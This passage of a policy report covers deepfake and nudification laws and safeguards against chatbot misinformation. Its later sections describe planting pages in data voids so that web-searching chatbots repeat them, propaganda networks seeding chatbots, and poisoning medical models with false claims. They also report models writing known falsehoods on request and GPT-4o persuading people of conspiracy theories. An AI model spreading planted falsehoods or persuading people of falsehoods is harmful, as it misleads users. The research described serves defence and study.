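Britain has adopted the same deadline in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. UKTN (2026) reports that the duty covers copies as well as the original upload, and that the government can create a secure "do not share" list of abusive images for platforms to check images against. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, people who fail to comply may be personally criminally liable.

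The start date of the British duty is less clear. UKTN described it as already binding the day after the Act became law in April, while Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date for the Act as a whole. Only some provisions took effect that day, according to DWF's briefing, so the 48-hour rule may start later. Separately, on 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

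The EU has no fixed deadline for removing deepfakes, as Shultz, Heumann and colleagues point out in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), a study for the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content, but only very large platforms and search engines must assess wider risks. Most of the sites in the study are small, and many operate from outside the EU.

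### Who appears on deepfake sites

Two audits by Agora looked for European politicians on such sites. The earlier one, *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), covers 5,872 members of the 27 national parliaments, or 94.4 per cent of those sitting in lower or single chambers. Between 16 and 20 July, software searched Google for their names on 160 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. The method did not involve contacting the sites' operators or downloading sexual images.

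The audit found 138 women from 22 countries and nine men. That is one in 14 women and, if the published share of women is right, roughly one in 440 men (the study's summary rounds this to one in 500). After adjusting for age, prominence, politics and other factors, Shultz estimates that women's odds of exposure were 33 times those of men. Because this ratio is based on only nine men, the true one could easily be half or twice as large, but chance cannot explain a gap of this size. Women who were ministers or party leaders faced more exposure than their junior colleagues.

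"Exposure" includes more than appearing in a fake. It also covers "gateway" pages, which show a politician's biography and ordinary photographs next to a link to a nudify app. Requests for fakes count too, as do search records whose content could no longer be found. Eight of the nine men appeared only in such search records. However, the audit could not find fakes that people shared privately or posted without a name.

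Namesakes are another possible source of error. When Shultz tested the method on 100 invented names, seven matched real adult performers and the others produced nothing. About the same share of women politicians had a result, so the findings depend on how well the study excluded namesakes when it classified each result. The gateway pages should have been fairly easy to check because they contain biographical details.

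In an audit of the European Parliament between 26 and 30 September, Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for all 720 members and found 50 of them (46 women and four men). About one in six women members was affected, and every major political group had at least one affected member. The table shows the search results, and many members appear in more than one row.

| Result | Members |
|---|---|
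| Manipulated sexual imagery online | 8 |
| Gateway page linking to a nudify app | 22 |
| Active page, source pictures or a forum request under the member's name | 11 |
| Search record whose content is no longer findable | 37 |
| Search record from a website that authorities have removed | 26 |

All eight members of the European Parliament with manipulated sexual imagery online were women, about 3 per cent of the women members. That is far below one in six, but the gateway pages are a real risk because they put source photographs and a tool in the same place. The overall rate was higher than in national parliaments, but this audit also searched 40 more websites, so the difference doesn't show that members of the European Parliament are targeted more.

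### What remains after a site closes

Removing a website does not immediately remove it from search results. In June 2026 authorities seized CFAKE, a large deepfake site, but more than a month later Shultz still found 47 search records from it. At the end of September, Shultz and colleagues found that searches for ten members of the European Parliament still returned results from the site.

The same happened after a seizure in New York. On 14 September the Manhattan district attorney announced the seizure of 12 websites with sexual imagery of 1,200 people (Cole, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026). Eight of those domains had accounted for the exposure of 19 national politicians, and the first audit describes that exposure as eliminated. Yet about two weeks later, results from the New York seizures appeared in searches for ten members of the European Parliament.

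A dead link no longer shows the picture, but it can still connect a woman's name with a pornographic title. The researchers used a Google search limited to websites they chose, so some of these results may rank too low for an ordinary user to notice. They recommend that search engines remove every result from a domain once authorities have seized it. The EU's right to erasure currently applies to one person and one web address at a time.

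### Why the audit cannot show that laws failed

In the national audit, politicians in countries with specific deepfake laws were no less exposed than politicians elsewhere. Shultz attributes this to a gap in enforcement rather than a failure of policy, but the comparison cannot establish either explanation.

The websites are international, so an Italian offence may deter someone in Rome but not a person in another country who makes a fake of an Italian minister. Italy created its offence in October 2025, only nine months before the searches, so the audit may have counted pictures posted before then. Governments may also legislate because their politicians have suffered more abuse, which would make countries with laws look worse even if the laws helped.

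The audit also measured several things that these laws do not necessarily prohibit, such as a dead search record. A law might reduce the sharing of deepfakes in schools or by former partners without changing the number of politicians depicted in them on foreign websites. A better test would track new deepfakes in several countries before and after one of them changed its law. Researchers would also need to count prosecutions and removals to distinguish a badly designed law from one that nobody enforces.

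### Laws against the tools

Laws against publication usually apply after someone has made and shared the picture. Newer rules try to remove the tools used to make it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that create intimate fakes. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers systems that generate CSAM.

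The ban applies to providers whose systems are intended to make such material, such as nudify apps. It also applies to providers that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical changes. The regulation's explanatory text lists data cleaning, refusal training and filters on prompts and outputs among the possible safeguards. A service intended for consensual nude images should also have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, which a tick-box would hardly provide.

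A general image service can therefore break the rules even if it doesn't advertise itself as a nudifier. But the ban excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so it probably wouldn't cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok generated in January.

The AI Act also leaves out most private users, because its rules for those who use AI systems do not apply to personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph would therefore have to answer for it under national criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing such fakes when this is likely to cause serious harm.

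The EU's ban on AI nudification carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The one site that seemed to have closed was subject to Estonian law.

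News reports of this finding rely on the same analysis, so they do not independently confirm it. Benjamin Shultz, who wrote or co-wrote both Agora audits, also co-wrote the article in which Mantzarlis published the result. One day is also too short to judge a law's effect. The Green politicians who commissioned the research criticised the lack of immediate enforcement, while the Commission said it had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent such tools from spreading.

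Those companies may be easier to reach than anonymous site owners. Mantzarlis found that nudify sites still depended on services from Google and the internet company Cloudflare, and that the platform behind one site had advertised on Meta. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study by Morgan, Farid and Nightingale with a similar finding about websites that host the finished images. From 400 candidate addresses, they identified 88 sites with AI-generated NCII. The 38 sites dedicated to it used mainstream companies for hosting, security certificates, advertisements and email.

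Open-weight models are harder for regulators to control. At least two of the tested nudify sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A regulator can act against the site, but closing it would not remove copies of the model from other people's computers. Under the regulation, a developer's release strategy affects which corrections are considered reasonable. Shultz and colleagues want enforcement to also cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

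Since early 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create an intimate fake of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it, as the law firm JMW explains in *Non-consensual intimate images*. The Crime and Policing Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply nudification tools. As with the 48-hour duty, that offence did not necessarily take effect when the Act passed.

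The proposed US DEFIANCE Act would let people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue those who made or shared them. Damages could reach $150,000, or $250,000 in cases connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but the House of Representatives still had to vote on it. A right to sue could help when prosecutors decline a case, but the victim would still have to identify the person responsible and pay for a lawsuit.

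### The European labelling duty

The AI Act also has two labelling rules. Providers of generative systems must mark their output in a form that software can read, and professional users of those systems must tell viewers when they are seeing a deepfake (Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The duty to tell viewers has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers had to mark the output of new systems from the same date, but had until 2 December to do so for systems already on the market (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

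On 10 June the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies practical steps for meeting these duties. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have judged the code adequate for showing compliance. Even when a provider follows the code, platforms that strip metadata could remove its marks before a viewer sees the file. The duty to tell viewers also does not cover many private users, for the same reason as the nudifier ban.

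### Free speech and wrongful removal

Minnesota has passed its own law against nudification technology, and xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to block it in July 2026. Masnick (2026), writing on Techdirt, supports the lawsuit but condemns nudify apps and xAI's conduct. He argues that the law is clearly unconstitutional because it is so broad, and that a badly drafted ban lets Elon Musk pose as a defender of free speech. A broad ban on tools could also restrict medical software or lawful erotic art.

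The European Union justifies restricting free expression on the grounds that its ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, permits consensual material and requires only reasonable safeguards from general services. Cartoonish pictures and ordinary image enhancement remain lawful. American courts apply different constitutional rules, so this reasoning does not settle the Minnesota case. The narrow wording leaves more victims unprotected than a broader ban would, including people shown in bikinis in AI-generated images.

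The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, objected to the TAKE IT DOWN Act because people could use false reports to remove lawful material, and because the Act has no process for the uploader to contest a removal. Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself too. If a platform can't decide within 48 hours whether a picture is lawful, deletion is the safer choice, because the platform risks a $53,088 penalty for keeping an unlawful picture online but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith.

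Supporters can reply that a request needs a signature, enough information to find the picture, and a good-faith statement that the person did not consent. Leaving an intimate picture up is also often more harmful than wrongly removing a picture, because a platform can restore what it removed but cannot make people forget what they saw. This is a strong argument for removing first and checking afterwards. It is compatible with letting the uploader appeal, since the picture can stay offline during the appeal.

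Appeals matter more when platforms share their decisions. Under the British plan, as JMW describes it, one report would remove content from several platforms and trigger automatic deletion whenever it was uploaded again. Victims would no longer have to make a long series of separate requests, but one false report could remove a news photograph or lawful satire from all of those platforms.

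## Safeguards against misinformation: source selection, grounding and correction

Software can match a reported picture by its hash, but anyone can reword a false claim endlessly. Whether the claim is true depends on facts outside the text, and those facts can change. "Britain is a member of the European Union" was true in January 2020 and false in February. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on detection, points out that language patterns do not reveal whether a health claim is scientifically valid, and that classifiers may do worse on new topics.

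According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, language models can similarly accept a false medical recommendation because it is written in confident clinical language, for example in a hospital discharge note.

Providers need different safeguards for users who want accurate information and users who want to spread falsehoods. Better sources can help a chatbot give a true answer to a parent who asks whether a supplement is safe. They won't stop a propagandist who asks for an article about a scandal that never happened, because the propagandist may already know the truth.

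### Choosing sources for the training data

One way to keep a chatbot from repeating false claims is to leave unreliable websites out of its training data. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) did this for an open-weight model that covers 34 European languages, described in *TildeOpen LLM*. Their blocklist includes Russian outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. They describe compliance with the sanctions as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice.

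A good deal of propaganda remained in the Russian text, so the team also filtered it by subject. Software sorted the documents into 200 groups by vocabulary, and the team removed the groups about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, which made up about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, so the Russian-language web mostly presents the state's view. But filtering by subject probably also removed articles by exiled Russian journalists who contradict that view. The team did not train a comparison model without this filter or test the finished model for political bias, so the filter's effect on the model's answers is unknown.

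Developers can also give some sources more weight. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3 on all of English Wikipedia about 3.4 times but on less than half of a much larger collection of filtered web pages, so a Wikipedia passage came up nearly eight times as often as one from the web collection. Weighting is less drastic than a blocklist, but it cannot help with a rumour that no reliable source has discussed. Adding corrections to the training data might help. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models may answer questions about false narratives much better when their training data includes fact-checking articles.

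### Training a model to admit uncertainty

Developers can also train a model to prefer accurate answers. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) automatically scored a model's draft answers for accuracy and trained it to favour the more accurate ones. The trained model's error rate was 58 per cent lower than that of Meta's chat model of the same size on biographies, and 40 per cent lower on medical questions.

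Many tests discourage models from admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose deducting points for wrong answers. With a deduction of three points, a model that has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

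points from answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above 0.75.

OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older model declined 1 per cent of them and got 75 per cent wrong, while the newer one declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong. Both answered almost the same share correctly. The models differed in other ways too, so willingness to decline may not explain the whole difference in wrong answers. Training a model to decline when it is unsure does little against a popular myth, because a model that has read the myth thousands of times may be confident of it.

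### Grounding, and questions with few reliable pages

A grounded chatbot retrieves pages before it answers, so it can use a correction published that morning or one in a language the user cannot read. The digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield told NPR that a chatbot had found the only refutation of one conspiracy theory in a Turkish source.

Grounding can fail even when the retrieved pages are accurate, because the model may add claims of its own. In a Washington University in St. Louis study cited by NPR, about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the listed sources. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that a summary sometimes draws on several pages.

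A more serious failure occurs when few reliable pages exist on a subject, a gap researchers call a data void. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, identified or created 56 data voids and published a single page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subjects. The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of the answers, or 42 per cent excluding the sites that were hardest for search engines to find.

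The chatbots used or cited the planted content in 29.6 per cent of their answers. They attached a warning in only 26.8 per cent of those cases, so roughly 22 per cent of all answers passed the content on without a warning. Asking sceptically helped only slightly. The questions included the planted terms, so these figures apply to people who have already heard a rumour and look it up, not to people asking about health or politics in general.

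In such cases grounding can make an answer worse. A model without web search might invent claims about an unknown supplement, but it cannot repeat claims from a sales page published last week. According to NPR, Wack's working paper also found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

The gaps may be larger in some languages than in others. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that government-controlled news was over-represented in web crawls for Belarusian and Uyghur. Systems that retrieved articles from the collection gave less factual answers, especially when the articles came from outlets aimed at foreign audiences.

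A provider can withhold an answer when the sources are poor. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating AI summaries for them, but this protects only people who ask those questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, suggest that search engines should detect topics with few reliable sources, show a warning and pass it to chatbots. They also suggest working with news organisations to fill these gaps in advance.

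### Did propagandists seed the chatbots?

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an earlier warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Targeting chatbots in this way became known as "LLM grooming".

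The reports were unclear about how the claims reached the chatbots. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data, but the NewsGuard statement quoted in the article refers to "retrieved data", which a chatbot finds by searching. A blocklist for training data would not stop a chatbot from retrieving the same sites later.

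Alyukov and colleagues doubted that grooming was the explanation. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions repeatedly, from Britain and Switzerland, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim, while 34 cited a Pravda site, usually without endorsing the claim. Whether a chatbot cited a Pravda site depended heavily on the question.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
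|---|---|---|
| Widely reported claims | 96 | 0 |
| Claims taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else. The results fit this explanation for the citations, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited a Pravda site. Its false answers could have come from its training data, other websites or guesswork. Pages planted in training data could also have their greatest effect on obscure claims, because few accurate pages would contradict them.

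The two explanations are also compatible. Lawfare attributes some chatbot failures to the unintended effects of false stories spreading across the web, and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target data voids. A data void can therefore explain why a chatbot repeated a false page without ruling out that someone planted the page.

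Researchers could separate the two routes by training two otherwise identical models, one with the Pravda pages and one without. They would ask both models the same questions without web search, with search that includes Pravda sites, and with search that blocks them. If only the model trained on Pravda repeated a claim without search, the training data would be responsible. If both models repeated it only when search could reach Pravda sites, retrieval would be responsible. Testing both obscure and widely reported claims would show how much gaps in coverage matter.

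Nobody has published such a test for Pravda, but two studies each cover half of the design. Graf and colleagues isolated the effect of training by training models on known amounts of planted text. Guerra and colleagues tested the effect of retrieval alone by publishing new pages that existing models could not have seen in training.

### Checking a medical claim against a knowledge graph

A provider can also check an answer after the model has written it. Alber and colleagues, who poisoned language models with false medical claims, built such a check using a knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the relationships between them. The check could be applied, for example, to a chatbot's claim that antibiotics cure the flu.

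1. Software extracts the claim as two terms and a relationship: antibiotics, treat, flu.
2. It matches each term to the graph's vocabulary, so that "flu" becomes "influenza".
3. It looks for a relationship in the graph that says antibiotics treat influenza.
4. It finds none, and flags the passage as possible misinformation.

The claim would have passed if the chatbot had named an antiviral drug that the graph lists as a treatment for influenza. According to NYU Langone, the check works with any language model and takes almost no time.

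It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content in the researchers' test, with an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. These two figures imply a precision of

(0.857 × 0.919) / (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80,

so about one flag in five was a false alarm. (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the precision as 81.3 per cent, which does not quite fit the other two figures.)

False alarms would probably be more common in everyday use, where fewer answers are harmful. If half the test passages were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of the harmless ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers were harmful, it would then catch 46 of them and wrongly flag about 214 of the rest. A provider could use the flags to trigger a second check, but blocking every flagged answer would withhold a lot of good advice.

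Some false alarms are unavoidable because a relationship missing from a knowledge graph may be new or unrecorded. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, treat gaps more cautiously. If a term is missing from the graph, their system labels the claim unverifiable and does not score it. Otherwise, it finds the shortest chain of relationships between the claim's two terms. It gives a higher score to a short chain whose relationships resemble the one in the claim, and a lower score to a chain that runs through very general terms.

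The graph has 3.4 million concepts. The system's scores correlated fairly well (0.70) with doctors' ratings of whole answers. Finding the exact error was harder, and the system identified the claims doctors had marked as the worst in an answer with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Alber and colleagues, because this task is harder than flagging a harmful passage.

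Neither method would work well for political news. Influenza treatment changes slowly, and medical institutions maintain agreed lists of terms and relationships. The claim that Ukraine shelled a monastery would fit the same format, but somebody would have to establish who shelled it before adding the answer to the graph, and the false version might have spread by then. Many political claims also concern motives or blame, or mislead by omission, and a graph cannot check those by looking up a relationship between two terms.

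### When the user wants the falsehood

Developers can train a model to refuse requests for misinformation, but a model may comply even when it can identify the claim as false. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models to write messages that falsely treated a brand-name drug and its generic equivalent as different drugs. The models could identify the two as the same drug, yet some complied with every request. Better instructions and fine-tuning increased refusals without noticeably reducing the models' general abilities.

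That worked because the request contradicted a fact available to the model. But a request for an article about a minister's secret bank account may come from a novelist, a journalist with documents or a propagandist. If the model refuses to write anything it can't verify, it can't help the novelist or the journalist.

Providers can also look for patterns across many requests and ban the accounts involved, as OpenAI did with the Russian and Iranian campaigns it exposed in October 2026. A ban stops that account and can alert platforms and journalists to the rest of the operation. There is little evidence on whether bans reduce the amount of propaganda, and operators can open new accounts or switch to another model. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports that small models running on ordinary hardware can maintain invented personas for influence campaigns, though the personas'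 consistency might make them easier to detect.

### Watermarks for text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a secret rule selects a set of favoured words before each new word, and the model chooses from that set more often than it otherwise would. If half the vocabulary is favoured each time, a 200-word passage written without the watermark should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations higher, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 passages.

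*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) tested a related method on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in users' ratings. Watermarks are therefore practical for a large service, but they need a fairly long text. In another study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), people thoroughly rewrote watermarked passages, and the detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise the pattern with very few false alarms, which is far longer than most social media comments.

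A watermark also doesn't show whether text is accurate. A correct AI-written summary of vaccine research would carry one, while a lie that someone typed by hand would not. These studies measured detection and quality but did not test whether watermarks make false claims spread less or persuade fewer people.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The evidence that chatbots can correct misinformation is stronger. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in a short conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not measurably faded two months later. About a quarter of the participants no longer leaned towards believing the theory. A professional fact-checker examined 128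 of the model's claims and rated 99.2 per cent true and none false.

The effect lasted longer than the political persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, which had lost more than half its strength after a month. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and a committed believer may never ask a chatbot to challenge the theory.

A brief verdict seems to work less well. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people ChatGPT's judgements of political headlines. The model correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its judgements did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact checks written by people did. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more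 when the model was unsure about them.

A language model's ability to correct false beliefs can also be used to create them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. It was about as persuasive in both directions, and OpenAI's standard safeguards did little to stop it from promoting conspiracies. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its arguments for conspiracies, and a later corrective conversation reversed the beliefs it had created. An accuracy rule that users cannot remove might therefore limit deliberate misuse while still allowing the model to argue a case.

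### Who decides which sources are reliable

All of these safeguards require someone to decide what counts as accurate, and many people object to a technology company doing so. Companies have misjudged open questions before. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made, and it stopped that May as the virus's origin came under renewed investigation. A similar misjudgment in a chatbot could have a greater effect than removing posts, because millions of people may get the same answer without seeing the sources it left out.

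The usual reply is that companies cannot avoid choosing, because a search engine has to put some page first and a developer has to decide which web pages to train on. Wack told NPR that traditional search tools were never perfectly neutral either. Using every available page would also favour misinformation sites, since they are much less likely than reputable news sites to block AI crawlers.

This reply is right that neutrality is not an option, but it does not justify any particular choice. A rule against citing a site that impersonates a newspaper is easier to defend than the removal of every Russian document about history. For disputed questions, a company can have its chatbot describe the disagreement and name the sources on each side. It can also publish its blocklists and the reasons for them, so that an excluded outlet can appeal and researchers can test whether the exclusions made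 the answers more accurate.
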